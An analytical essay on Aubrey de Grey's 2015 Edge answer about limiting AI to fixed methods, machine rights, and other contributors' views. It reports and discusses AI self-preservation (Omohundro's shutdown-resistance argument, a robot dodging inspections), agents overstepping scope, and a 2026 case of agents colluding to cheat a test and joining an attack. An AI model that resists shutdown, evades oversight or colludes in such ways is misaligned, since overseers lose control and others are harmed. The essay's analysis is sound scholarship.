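# Aubrey de Grey's "When Is a Minion Not a Minion?" (Edge, 2015)

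## The 2015 Edge question and de Grey's earlier views on AI

Aubrey de Grey's *When Is A Minion Not A Minion?* (2015) is a short essay on what artificial-intelligence research should aim for. De Grey, an English researcher on ageing who began his career in AI, wants machines to take over the work people would rather not do, choosing among methods that their designers have fixed in advance. He opposes building machines that invent their own methods, mainly because people could not settle what rights such machines should have. He is less worried about the more familiar danger of a machine improving itself until nobody can control it, because he suspects that this kind of self-improvement is mathematically impossible.

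The essay was one of 186 answers to a question that the website Edge.org posed in January 2015. Each year John Brockman, the literary agent who published and edited Edge, asked many scientists, philosophers, artists and writers one question, put their answers online, and later collected them in a book. Earlier questions included "What is your dangerous idea?" in 2006 and "What will change everything?" in 2009, which de Grey also answered.

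Brockman's Edge question for 2015 was "What do you think about machines that think?" In the prompt, he wrote that the philosophical debates of the 1980s over whether computers can "really" think had led to newer ones about how people should deal with AIs. He raised the possibility of existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's recent warning that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He also asked whether AIs want or expect civil rights, whether they have feelings, what kind of government an AI would choose for people, and whether people and AIs would include each other in their "circles of empathy." De Grey's essay discusses both the risks and the question of rights, but gives more weight to rights.

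The contributors included several people whose work the essay touches on directly: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had just published a book on superintelligence; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent more than a decade on how to keep a self-improving machine safe; and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The answers totaled about 131,500 words, or roughly 700 each, so de Grey had room to state a mathematical conjecture and a moral argument but little room to defend either.

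### Man-Made Minions

De Grey took a degree in computer science at Cambridge in 1985 and went to work at Sinclair Research, the British home-computer firm, as an AI researcher and software engineer. In 1986, 29 years before the essay, he and a colleague, Aaron Turner, founded a company called Man-Made Minions Ltd to build an automatic program verifier. A verifier takes a program and an exact statement of what it should do, and tries to prove that the program will always do it. For a sorting program, it would try to prove that every possible list will be sorted correctly, whereas a tester might check the results on a thousand lists.

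That work has some bearing on the essay's mathematics. No verifier can correctly assess every program, a limit closely tied to the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. De Grey's later conjecture about self-improvement is an analogy with Turing's result. He also kept up mathematics as a hobby, and in 2018 he made the first progress in over sixty years on a well-known problem about colouring the plane.

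The essay opens with de Grey's motive for going into AI. He told the podcaster Tim Doyle, in *The Scientist Who Plans To End Aging Forever*, that he had started programming at 15, found he was good at it, and decided that he could do most for the world by addressing "the problem of work", the time people spend on things they would not do unpaid. He gave much the same account in *Why it is a sin NOT to strive to develop medicine* (2013), a talk to a conference of Mormon transhumanists, where he said it was a shame that people go down mines and serve hamburgers when they could be enriching each other's lives. Both accounts are recollections, but the company's name is evidence from 1986 that he had servant machines in mind.

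The essay gives work the "silver medal" among humanity's problems but doesn't say which problem ranks first. De Grey's other statements leave little doubt that it is ageing, which he told Doyle he had always thought was by far the bigger problem. He had left it to biologists until he found that few of them were working on it. He told Yuri Deigin in *Dr. Aubrey de Grey* that he switched fields fully in about 1995. By 2015 he was chief science officer of the SENS Research Foundation, which looks for ways to repair the damage that builds up in ageing bodies.

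### Superintelligence, self-improvement and friendliness

De Grey contrasts his minions with machines that would far exceed people "in every sphere of cognition". Such machines are usually called superintelligences. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it cannot negotiate a contract or design a vaccine.

De Grey distinguishes two easily confused ways a machine might become so capable. In iterative self-improvement, a machine gains new abilities while its way of deciding what to do stays the same. For example, a laboratory robot might learn to operate a microscope, then use what the microscope shows to learn to grow a new kind of cell. It may gain a great many skills this way, but it still chooses its next experiment by the procedure it started with.

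In recursive self-improvement, the machine also improves its own algorithms for deciding what to do, so each improvement can help to make the next. Suppose the robot rewrites its planning program so that it weighs twice as many plans per hour, then uses the faster program to look for another rewrite. If the first doubling took eight days and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times are 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, and any number of doublings fits within sixteen days. De Grey reports the suggestion that recursive improvement could be exponential or faster, and too fast for any attempt to stop it, and this is the sort of arithmetic behind that suggestion. It assumes that each rewrite is no harder to find than the last. If each one needs four times as much searching, then even at double the speed the times become 8, 16, 32 and so on, and the process slows down.

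The essay uses "friendly AI" to mean an AI that reliably keeps goals that are good for people, even while it improves itself. Keeping those goals through self-improvement is the hard part. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* describes one way to fail. Researchers with a shallow understanding build an AI that can improve itself haphazardly. Its changes make it more capable on balance, but some of them also shift its values. Eventually it can guarantee the effects of its own changes, and from then on its values stay fixed at whatever they have become. Yudkowsky thought his argument would still hold if this process took two years rather than a week. De Grey calls the drift "goal creep", and he wrote in 2015 that much work on preventing it had made "precious little progress".

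### De Grey on self-improving machines, 2006 to 2015

De Grey was already familiar with this problem. In 2006 he was an adviser to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that worked mainly on friendly AI and has since been renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The "singularity" in its name is a point at which technology advances so fast that people can no longer foresee even what kind of world will follow. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) posted a transcript of his talk at the 2006 Singularity Summit, *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007).

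In the talk, de Grey treated recursive self-improvement as something people might well achieve. He reported the prevailing view that it was the only route to smarter-than-human machines, and he expected a "hard take-off" once such machines existed, in which they would bring about the singularity "in next to no time". He thought human brains and culture would reach the singularity without them, but more slowly. His one reservation about the timetable was that people might lose enthusiasm for the singularity, just as nobody has flying cars or a base on Mars because people "can't be bothered". But he thought this was less likely to happen with AI than with spaceflight, because developing algorithms is mostly mental work and needs only fairly cheap hardware.

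De Grey did not know whether friendly AI was possible. He said one can define friendliness by its outcome, which is that the machines don't kill everybody, but a programmer needs a definition exact enough for a computer to work with, and he was unsure that anyone could produce one. He still thought it worth trying because he accepted the Singularity Institute's argument that if somebody careless built a self-improving machine without the friendly property, it might get rid of humanity rather quickly, so somebody careful should build a friendly one first. He supported the project more as a defense than out of enthusiasm for the singularity, which he was "not sure" would be a good thing at all. He thought a pace of progress that human brains could manage might turn out to be best.

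Three years later, he sounded more cheerful in his answer to the 2009 Edge question, *The Unmasking of True Human Nature*. He named self-improving AI, machines that build things atom by atom, and medicine that defeats ageing as the technologies most likely to transform the world. "They're all likely to happen," he wrote, probably within a few decades. He thought it unlikely that any of them would wipe humanity out, and he expected superintelligent computers to help protect the Earth from asteroids and nearby supernovae. The passage on AI cites what "numerous experts attest", so he may have been reporting a consensus he had not examined closely, though the forecast that follows is his own.

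De Grey expressed the doubt within months, in an interview with the transhumanist publication *h+ Magazine* that Futurismic quotes in *Aubrey de Grey on the Singularity*. He said that the strongest kind of singularity could come only from fully autonomous, recursively self-improving computer systems, because otherwise human intelligence would remain part of the process and drastically limit its speed. He was "not at all convinced" that such systems were possible. He granted that self-modifying code is easy to write, but said that the part that changes is always a tiny component of a program that otherwise stays the same. A system that could modify enough of itself might, he said, "turn out to be mathematically impossible". *Interview With Aubrey de Grey at h+ Magazine*, posted on the blog Fight Aging! in September 2009, carries other answers from what appears to be the same interview.

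The suspicion in the 2015 essay was at least five years old, and de Grey's earlier reason for it was weak. Programmers have so far made only small parts of their programs self-modifying, but this is a fact about programming practice and does not show that a larger part could never change. A program can also write a successor from scratch instead of modifying itself. The 2015 essay covers that case by conjecturing a limit on what any program can write, including a new version of itself. De Grey does not explain in either the interview or the essay why he moved from "likely" to "impossible".

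His view of whether people should build inventive machines changed later, and more sharply. In the 2009 interview that Fight Aging! excerpted, he said he strongly supported research towards computers much smarter than people, because they might solve the trickier problems of ageing much faster than people could. His doubt that machines could rewrite themselves without limit evidently did not deter him. In 2011 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked him about a machine with the general intelligence of a great human scientist, which would combine human-like creative thought with statistical analysis of all existing biological data. Fight Aging!'s *A Conversation with Aubrey de Grey on Aging and AI* (2011) contains his reply. He doubted that such a machine could defeat ageing in five or ten years by analysis alone, since somebody would still have to do the experiments, but he was "all for" developing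 it because even a small gain in time would save a lot of lives.

The 2015 essay argues against building machines like Goertzel's, which is creative and would look for methods that nobody had given it. De Grey does not mention his earlier support there, or ageing, although by his own figures ageing kills about 100,000 people a day. On the reasoning he gave Goertzel, building only minions would mean more deaths if an inventive machine could bring the cure forward, but the essay does not consider this when it argues for stopping at minions. He also does not seem to have held this position very firmly afterwards. In 2018 he told Deigin that some people were working on AI because they did not trust biologists like him to defeat ageing in time. He said that was fine, and that if they turned out to be right he would be "just as happy" for them to save his life.

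## The essay's argument for machines with a fixed set of methods

De Grey ranks work second among humanity's problems, and he thinks the ultimate goal of AI is to hand it over to minions, robots with enough common sense to do it under minimal supervision. Other researchers want machines that also discover how to do things nobody can yet do, and that use each discovery to make further discoveries. Most of the essay explains why he thinks this is a worse goal.

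De Grey rejects recursive self-improvement as a goal because he suspects it is mathematically impossible. He says he does not reject it because inventive machines might run amok, though that is the first danger the essay describes. His other reason is a problem he is "absolutely" worried about: any creative machine, whether its creativity is technical or artistic, undermines the distinction between people and machines, and people would then have to work out what rights it has.

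De Grey's conjecture that machines cannot improve themselves recursively applies to fewer machines than his worry about rights does. If the conjecture is right, research aimed at recursive self-improvement is wasted. But a machine could still invent new methods without ever changing how it makes decisions, and the conjecture gives no reason not to build one. The case against inventive machines in general therefore rests on rights. De Grey admits that his conjecture is too shaky to reassure anyone about safety, and he calls it vital that a minion could not improve itself recursively even if he turned out to be wrong.

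### Common sense and awareness

De Grey defines common sense narrowly. A machine has it if it can use very incomplete information to pick a nearly optimal method for a given goal from a set its designers have specified "parametrically" in advance. This means the designers can define types of method with adjustable settings instead of listing every option. For example, a cleaning robot might have four ways to clean a floor, each with ten levels of water and ten of pressure, for 400 options in all. When it meets a stain it cannot identify, it estimates what the stain probably is and picks one of the 400 options rather than mixing a solvent of its own.

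The definition deliberately leaves out "thinking", by which de Grey means looking outside the set for something better than anything in it. Thinking requires what he calls awareness. A machine is aware of its goal if the permitted ways to reach it are open-ended, because it can then look for options it has not considered. This definition of awareness does not mention feeling. A program that kept inventing new ways to load a truck would be aware of its goal even if it felt nothing, while a robot that had only its 400 options would not be, even if it suffered every time it mopped.

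### Method creep

De Grey worries that a machine might come to use methods nobody approved, which he calls "method creep". He claims that designers can safely eliminate this risk through "inclusion rather than exclusion", which means listing the methods a machine may use instead of those it may not. Computer-security engineers have preferred the same rule since the 1970s. A legitimate user who lacks a permission will complain and get it fixed, but an intruder can exploit a forgotten prohibition for years without anyone noticing.

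De Grey's example is an urgent job that many machines could finish sooner than one. He gives no figures, but suppose that the job takes one machine 100 hours and divides evenly, and that each machine can build a copy of itself in 10 hours. Three rounds of copying take 30 hours and produce 8 machines, which finish the job in another 12.5 hours, for a total of 42.5. This is the fastest plan, since two rounds would give a total of 45 hours and four would give 46.25. An inventive machine could find this plan. A minion would work alone for the full 100 hours unless copying was on its list of methods, even if it in some sense "knows" that copying would be a good idea.

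Keeping to the list adds 57.5 hours to the job here, but nobody has to wonder when the copying will stop. With enough materials, another twenty rounds of copying would take a little over eight days and produce more than eight million machines. Designers who want the job finished faster can add copying to the list with a limit of three rounds, but a person has to think of that method first.

### Problems with the list

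A list of permitted steps can still allow plans that nobody foresaw. With 20 permitted actions, there are 20<sup>10</sup>, or about 10 trillion, sequences of ten, too many for a designer to inspect. A household robot that is allowed to carry things, open doors and switch on appliances is allowed to take every step needed to dry the laundry in the oven. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer, had to give up the ability to predict its particular moves, although the rules of chess fixed every legal move in advance.

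De Grey's best reply is that his definition refers to methods, so the list should contain whole procedures. Designers can check 400 ways to clean a floor. They can list single steps where no combination of steps can do harm, as with Deep Blue, which could do nothing worse than lose at chess. This reply works, but building the minion then takes much more work, because someone has to write a procedure for every chore in which the steps might combine to do harm.

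A fixed list also does not fix a badly chosen goal. If a warehouse owner tells a minion to dispatch as many parcels per hour as it can, the minion will pick the fastest approved handling speed and break the crockery. This is not goal creep, because the goal was wrong from the start and never changed. The list does limit the damage, because the minion can do no worse than the worst method on it, which the owner can identify beforehand.

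The hardest problem for a machine meant to need little supervision is that ordinary common sense includes improvising, such as hammering in a tent peg with a shoe or putting a saucepan under a leak. De Grey stipulates his own meaning of common sense "for present purposes", so he is not misusing the term, but the machine's inability to improvise still matters. A minion with no suitable method can stop and call its owner. If it lacks a method for 1% of 200 daily tasks, it calls twice a day, which many owners would tolerate, and its makers can add the missing methods later.

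Stopping is sometimes dangerous, however. Massacci, a security researcher at the University of Trento, observes that refusing whatever nobody has expressly permitted assumes that a refusal leaves the system in a safe state. This is usually true of a locked file, but not of a robot nurse whose patient has stopped breathing and whose list does not cover resuscitation. The designers can add resuscitation, but the objection mainly concerns emergencies they failed to imagine.

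### The agents of 2026

The leading AI agents of 2026 meet de Grey's definition of being aware of their goals. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes them as language models running inside software that gives them memory, tools and the means to plan. They choose among possible actions, revise their plans when something fails, and pursue a goal without continuous human guidance. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser and worked out how to exploit them. In almost every case it did so after a single request to look for a flaw, and nobody gave it a list of ways to break in.

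Limiting such an agent to a short list of tools would not make it a minion. If one of the tools lets it write and run programs, it can use any method that a computer can carry out. Removing that tool would take away much of what makes the agent useful. The *June 2026 progress report* from METR, an organization that tests AI agents, says that agents can now complete some tasks that would take people weeks. It is hard to see how anyone could list in advance the methods needed for weeks of unfamiliar work.

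METR also rates incidents by "overreach", meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond the scope its user intended, for instance by acquiring resources it was not meant to have. This is close to method creep. In the largest case so far, METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had helped each other cheat on a test, and that 700 of them had joined an attack on another company (summarized in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). De Grey was right that machines free to find their own methods will find some that nobody wants. That doesn't settle whether minions could do enough of the same work to replace those machines, and buyers have so far preferred machines that find their own methods.

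### Why de Grey thinks machine rights are impossible to settle

De Grey holds that objective moral judgments build on agreed norms, which people form by examining what they would want for themselves. This works tolerably well between people, who want many of the same things, but badly for animals, whose rights people are deeply unsure about. Thinking machines could differ from people far more than animals differ from each other. He concludes that judging the machines' rights seems "impossible even in principle", and that people should avoid having to try.

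The essay's step from animals to machines is weaker than it looks, because one shared feature can support a norm between beings that have little else in common. People disagree about whether to eat mice or experiment on them, but hardly anyone thinks it is fine to torture one for fun, and this agreement does not depend on knowing what a mouse's life is like. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* argues that if it is wrong to inflict pain on a mouse without a strong reason, it is also wrong to inflict it on any AI that can feel pain.

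De Grey's own example, the right to reproduce when resources are limited, is harder. Among people, he says, compromises based on economic incentives seem to work adequately, but he does not see how to find such a compromise for a "species" with almost unlimited reproductive potential. If the number of copies of a program doubled every hour, one copy would become nearly 17 million in a day, given enough computers to run them.

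Bostrom and Yudkowsky had worked through this case before de Grey wrote his essay. Many people believe both that adults may decide how many children to have and that society must provide for children whose parents cannot. A person whose mind runs on a computer might want as large a clan as possible and make copies of themselves, and each copy would do the same. Soon the clan could not pay its electricity bill, and the welfare system would step in. If the clan grew faster than the economy, the money would run out, and society could not uphold both norms. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call these norms "mid-level" principles, suited to beings who need nine months to produce a baby and fifteen to twenty years to raise it. Such principles can change when the facts change, while more basic ones stay in place.

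Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), two philosophers writing eight months after de Grey's essay, describe a worse version of the problem in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They imagine a machine that can divide and merge at will. On November 1 it splits into a million beings, each of which claims unemployment benefit. On November 2 they all vote. On November 3 they merge into a single being that has a million payments and expects its candidate to take office. Any system that gives equal shares to individuals can be exploited this way.

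Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest asking what rules would be acceptable for people if they had the same powers as digital minds. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would probably require parents to post a bond to cover each child's needs, or issue permits by quota. Somebody who duplicated himself might have to share his voting power with the copies. If such rules would be fair to people, similar ones may be fair to digital minds.

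This comes close to answering de Grey directly. It uses his own procedure of asking what people would want for themselves, and the bond is the sort of economic compromise he could not identify. It works best for minds that resemble human ones. Shulman and Bostrom say that some digital minds could differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, and de Grey's doubt is more convincing for those minds. Not everyone accepts limits on copying, either. *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* criticizes people who want strong limits on reproduction, and its author thinks that controlling digital minds to keep them servile "looks a lot like slavery".

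### Machines of disputed status

Schwitzgebel and Garza give advice much like de Grey's. If engineers become able to build machines whose moral status is reasonably disputable, they should consider an "Excluded Middle Policy" of building only machines whose status is clear. Otherwise, people may commit slavery and murder without realizing it by wrongly denying machines rights, or sacrifice real human interests by granting rights to machines that have no interests.

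But the policy would allow a machine that clearly deserved full rights, whereas de Grey would stop well short of building one. Schwitzgebel and Garza mainly worry that nobody will be able to tell whether a machine is conscious. De Grey thinks people could not settle a machine's rights even if they understood it perfectly, because it would be so unlike them. Schwitzgebel and Garza partly agree with this too. They compare everyday moral intuition to everyday physics, which works for throwing stones but not for quantum mechanics, and they expect strange minds to unsettle ethics. They think ethics might settle again, perhaps differently in different societies, as people live with such minds and their reactions change. De Grey's phrase "impossible even in principle" rules that out, but he doesn't argue that norms must stay as they are.

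Researchers now study the disputed cases in working systems. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) recounts how Ren and colleagues measured "functional pleasure and pain" in language models while remaining agnostic about whether the models feel anything. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who found a "pain direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity, in 25 models. This pattern responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. Such results cannot show that the models feel pain. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) explains that rival theories point to different markers of consciousness, and that it is unclear whether any of them mean the same thing in a machine.

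These findings raise doubts about the claim that minions avoid the problem of rights. A fixed list of methods restricts what a machine may do, but nobody has shown that it also restricts what the machine can feel. Engineers who limited one of those 25 models to approved methods would have no obvious reason to expect the pain direction to disappear. De Grey could answer that a minion would never look for ways to copy itself or win elections, so the worst conflicts would not arise. That is true, but people might still owe the minion decent treatment.

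Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that feeling is necessary. They follow the philosopher John Rawls in treating a person as a being with a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and they argue that a machine could have both without feeling anything, though they do not think today's systems qualify. They agree with de Grey that human rights do not simply carry over to machines, because a machine would differ from people in what makes it the same individual over time, what it needs to go on existing, and why it would cooperate. De Grey would give up on the question, but they want a new political philosophy to answer it.

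Others think this attention is premature or mistaken. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025) argues against spending important resources on the question while AI is already causing other harms, such as bias and disinformation. Pope Leo XIV went further on October 30, 2026, when he told a meeting at the Vatican that machines are "tools, not persons" and feel neither joy nor pain. He said that giving them rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving people who suffer harm to face "a faceless entity" (English text in Marcus 2026, *Report from the Vatican*). De Grey also wants machines to remain tools, but he wants this because he thinks engineers could build machines that are more than tools.

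### Testing machine ethics on slightly aware machines

De Grey says he could have ended by telling people not to create aware machines, but he believes that any possible technology that anyone thinks desirable will eventually be developed. He instead wants people to think hard now about the rights of thinking machines, and to test their conclusions on machines that are "only slightly aware of their goals", well before recursive self-improvement arrives. He predicts that the best effort will fail utterly even at that early stage, and adds that "maybe such work will cease."

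This does not fit well with his belief that people will build whatever somebody desires, since a failed experiment in ethics should then not stop them. Perhaps he means that failure would change what people desire. A company might lose interest in inventive machines, for example, if it expected a court to treat it as a slave owner. He reasoned this way in 2006, when he attributed the lack of flying cars to people not being bothered. But his 2015 claim is about what "anyone" thinks desirable, so one company or government that still wanted such machines would be enough for them to be built. Leo XIV took the opposite view in the speech that Marcus printed, saying that AI's future is "not pre-determined" and that people must reject some uses of it when necessary. If Leo is right, the test could have the effect de Grey hopes for, but so could the plain advice de Grey thought useless.

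The test also needs a better measure than awareness in de Grey's sense, which reflects how freely a machine can look for methods and has little bearing on what anyone owes it. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) proposes duties that grow with the evidence of moral status, so that basic welfare protections apply widely and a requirement of consent applies only above a higher threshold. The experimenters could try out rules like these, but they would still have to decide what counts as failure, which de Grey does not say.

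De Grey wanted the ethics worked out first and tried on machines with very little awareness. A version of that experiment has begun, but companies built agents with a great deal of awareness, in his sense, while the ethics was still unsettled. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a welfare assessment with its Opus 4 model and has let some models end persistently abusive conversations, as a low-effort precaution in case their welfare matters. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no sign of progress slowing.

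## What other Edge contributors said about control and servitude

Contributors did not see the other responses before submitting their own, according to *Edge Essay* (2015), a blog post by Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who also answered the question. So where de Grey and another contributor agree or disagree, neither was replying to the other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which de Grey had advised in 2006, when it had a different name, later published extracts from 32 of the answers in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015).

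### Could a machine escape control?

In *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics* (2015), Omohundro argued that a machine will meet most goals, even ordinary ones, better if it stays switched on, gains computing power and money, and copies itself. For example, a program that translates 100 documents a day translates none while it is off, and 200 if it can make one equally good copy. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody programmed it to try to survive. Omohundro expected machines to act on such reasons in harmful ways unless designers built in human values.

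De Grey had noticed the same thing about copying, and his remedy is to leave such methods off the list of approved ones. A minion then has no approved way to lock its owner out of the controls or rent more computers, but it still has the incentive and may be able to act on it by choosing among the methods that remain. Suppose a delivery robot has two approved routes, and the shorter one passes a depot where engineers often stop it for inspection. If the robot counts only parcels delivered, it will take the longer route whenever the detour takes less time than the inspections. The list has kept the harm small, but the engineers have lost some of their control and may not know why.

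The psychologist Steven Pinker told Edge that fears of machines running amok were a waste of emotional energy. He asked why an intelligent system would want to disable its safeguards, since being smart is not the same as wanting something. Omohundro agreed that a machine's goals are separate from its intelligence, but his argument doesn't require a machine to seek power for its own sake, because the translation program's goal of producing translations is enough. Pinker's practical argument was better. He said engineers add safeguards as they go, as they did with table saws. He thought they would have plenty of time because AI progress was "hype-defyingly slow", but progress is no longer that slow.

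Omohundro saw some hope of controlling powerful machines because they must still obey physics and mathematics. Even the whole universe, used as a quantum computer, could not have found a hard 500-bit cryptographic key since the big bang, he wrote. Such a key has about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup> possible values. He wanted to build on limits like this with software that people could prove correct. De Grey's company set out to automate that kind of proof in 1986. A long key prevents guessing, but a machine could still trick someone into handing it over or find a flaw in the program that uses it. Omohundro called the computer infrastructure of 2015 "woefully inadequate".

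Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was more concerned with machines' goals. In the extract MIRI printed, he complained that AI researchers treat those goals as somebody else's responsibility. He warned that badly chosen goals could end the human species if the machines were more capable than people. He also thought that household robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values. This is a problem for minions, because a minion has to pick a nearly optimal method and so needs a way to rank methods. A robot with 400 approved ways to clean a floor still has to rank a baby's sleep above removing the last stain. Its designers can add a rule about babies, but they will need a great many such rules. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, Russell suggested that a machine could learn human values from existing research and by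 studying people itself.

Yudkowsky doubted that this would be easy. His answer, *The Value Loading Problem* (2015), describes designers who show a machine examples of happy, smiling people and label them as valuable. At first the method seems to work, and the machine makes people smile. Once it is clever enough, it fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces. Yudkowsky thought people might have to solve this problem on the first try. He also thought the algorithms of 2015 were too weak to show most of the difficulties, so nobody could test a solution on them.

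If he was right, de Grey's plan to test machine ethics on slightly aware machines has a similar weakness, because rules that worked for those machines might fail for more capable ones. But de Grey expects the rules to fail even on the slightly aware machines, and that failure would still be informative.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, wanted more safety research but did not propose a particular limit on machines. Tallinn (2015), in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, pointed out that Manhattan Project scientists had investigated whether a nuclear explosion could burn up the atmosphere. He thought AI deserved at least as much care because it can develop further technologies. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, also writing for Edge, gave human-level AI only about a 1% chance of arriving within ten years and 10% within thirty. But he wrote that when humanity's existence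 is at stake, even 99% confidence that all will be well is not enough. De Grey does fairly well by this standard, because he wants designers to block recursive self-improvement even though he strongly suspects it is impossible.

Several prominent AI researchers thought the danger was remote. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, argued in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) that people see a machine perform one task well and assume it has the wider competence a person would need. A program could label a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it could not tell a robot where to hold the bottle. Brooks compared the fear of runaway AI to seeing a better car engine and expecting warp drives soon. The distinction between performance and competence is useful, but his examples are dated, and the agents of 2026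 are far more versatile than the programs he had in mind.

In *Ask Not Can Machines Think* (2015), Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, objected to treating intelligence as a "monolithic superpower". He recalled spending an hour reading news about the Middle East and thinking, without finding a solution. He was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would not have found one either. He added that some problems need computing power that no amount of cleverness can replace. For example, a delivery round with 30 stops has about 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> possible routes. If a computer checks every route, making it a thousand times faster lets it handle only two more stops in the same time. But to escape control, a machine needs to be better than people at only a few things, such as breaking into computers.

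Tomaso Poggio of MIT thought intelligence was a set of solutions to independent problems, so he saw little reason to fear that a superhuman machine would appear suddenly. He still wanted constant monitoring, perhaps by an independent international organization, because he expected the risk from combining these solutions to grow faster than the number of solutions (his answer is among MIRI's extracts). Going from ten solutions to twenty, for example, raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. Language models have since weakened his premise that the problems are independent, because one model can write programs, translate and plan.

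The writer Nicholas Carr wrote on his blog Rough Type (2015) that he expected machines to keep doing what their programmers tell them to do. The OpenAI agents that joined an attack on another company are a clear counterexample.

De Grey fits neither group. He shares Brooks and Poggio's doubt that machines will improve themselves out of control, but he bases it on a suspected mathematical limit, while they based theirs on the state of the research. He also wants precautions, as Yudkowsky and Tallinn do. But if people could build an inventive machine that was reliably friendly, Yudkowsky would consider his problem solved, while de Grey would still object that nobody could settle what rights the machine had.

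Norvig worried most about unemployment and unequal incomes if machines displaced workers within years instead of generations. Minions that took over all unwanted work would cause this problem, and de Grey does not say how the people who used to do that work would earn a living.

### Limiting machines by design

Joshua Bongard, a roboticist at the University of Vermont, came closer to de Grey's idea of building limits into the machine. He wrote in *Manipulators and Manipulanda* (2015) that the danger of thinking machines will depend on exactly how much leeway people give them in fulfilling their goals. In his examples, a machine told to pull broken widgets off a conveyor belt will be useful but dull, and one told to educate a displaced worker may do a lot of good. A machine told to "survive, reproduce, and improve" will teach people the most about other ways of thinking, but may leave them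 very little time to use what they learn.

Bongard's instructions to all three machines end with "the best way possible", so he narrows the goal but leaves even the widget machine free to choose its methods. Narrowing the goal may not be enough, because if the machine's score rises with every broken widget it removes, it could start breaking good ones. De Grey would list the permitted ways to grip and discard a widget, and breaking them would not be on the list. Bongard proposed no such rule. He expected researchers to discover how to build all three machines and said that everyone should have a say in which ones to make.

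Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, was more specific. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, argued that a machine could set off runaway improvement only by repeating four steps:

1. It runs experiments on the world.
2. It discovers simplifying structures that make hard computations manageable.
3. It uses them to design new algorithms and computing devices.
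4. It gives these "offspring" the autonomy and resources to do the same.

The second step lets a machine get around Norvig's point about speed. For the delivery round with 30 stops, a well-known method reuses the best answers for smaller groups of stops instead of checking every route. It needs only about a trillion steps. Dietterich wanted machines to make discoveries like this because such discoveries could greatly advance science. He considered regulating research on machines that design algorithms, but thought the rules would be hard to enforce. He would instead restrict the resources that an automated designer can pass on to its products, and have people understand each new capability before they devote large resources to it.

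Dietterich would let a program search for faster ways to sort a list and then test the result on a small computer, while de Grey would not let it search at all. Dietterich's rule allows much more useful work, but it doesn't address de Grey's worry about rights, since the program would already be creative.

A limit on resources also has to account for better algorithms. Suppose a designer program has 1,000 processor-hours and may give its successor half, and each successor may give half of its share to the next. Together, the successors get less than 1,000 hours. But if each is also three times as efficient as the last, the tenth can do in about one processor-hour what would have taken the original nearly 58,000. This assumes that such gains can continue. Dietterich's demand that people understand each step would slow the process, but only if they stop and check. He also said it was easy in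 practice to limit what a new system may use, and he dismissed as science fiction the idea of a devious system that talks people into giving it more. METR now rates overreach by agents, which includes taking more than anyone meant to give them.

A story from the security researcher Bruce Schneier illustrates a weakness in de Grey's list. Schneier told Edge about two Swiss artists who programmed a bot to spend $100 in bitcoin each week on a random item from an anonymous internet market. It bought jeans, trainers and a baseball cap with a hidden camera, but also ten ecstasy tablets and a fake Hungarian passport. The bot never looked for a method beyond the one the artists had fixed in advance, but they had left one setting, the choice of item, far too wide. De Grey allows methods with adjustable settings, so a minion's safety depends on the range its designers permit for those settings.

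Designers would also face pressure to widen those ranges. In *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), the computer scientist Daniel Hillis compared thinking machines to corporations and governments, which people build to serve them and which develop goals of their own. Nineteenth-century English law restricted companies in a way similar to de Grey's list, allowing them to do only what their founding documents permitted. Lawyers responded by writing lists of purposes so long and general that they barely restricted the companies. A company selling minions would have a similar incentive, because owners would have reason to complain whenever a minion stopped for lack of a method.

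### Servants and their rights

Roger Schank, an AI researcher who had spent decades trying to model human thought, described the machines most like minions. In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, Schank (2015) said that everyone wants a personal servant and that a household robot would be the obvious first use for an intelligent machine. He said it should be able to learn from being told that it had overcooked dinner again, which a minion could do by choosing a shorter cooking time from its approved range. Schank saw no danger of robots forming a union, since nobody would have a reason to build that ability into a servant.

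Schank called the idea of granting machines civil rights "just plain silly", because he held that they cannot think and do not have human needs. De Grey reaches nearly the same policy, but because he takes the rights of creative machines so seriously that he wants to avoid building them. If Schank is right that machines lack needs, de Grey is giving up inventive machines unnecessarily.

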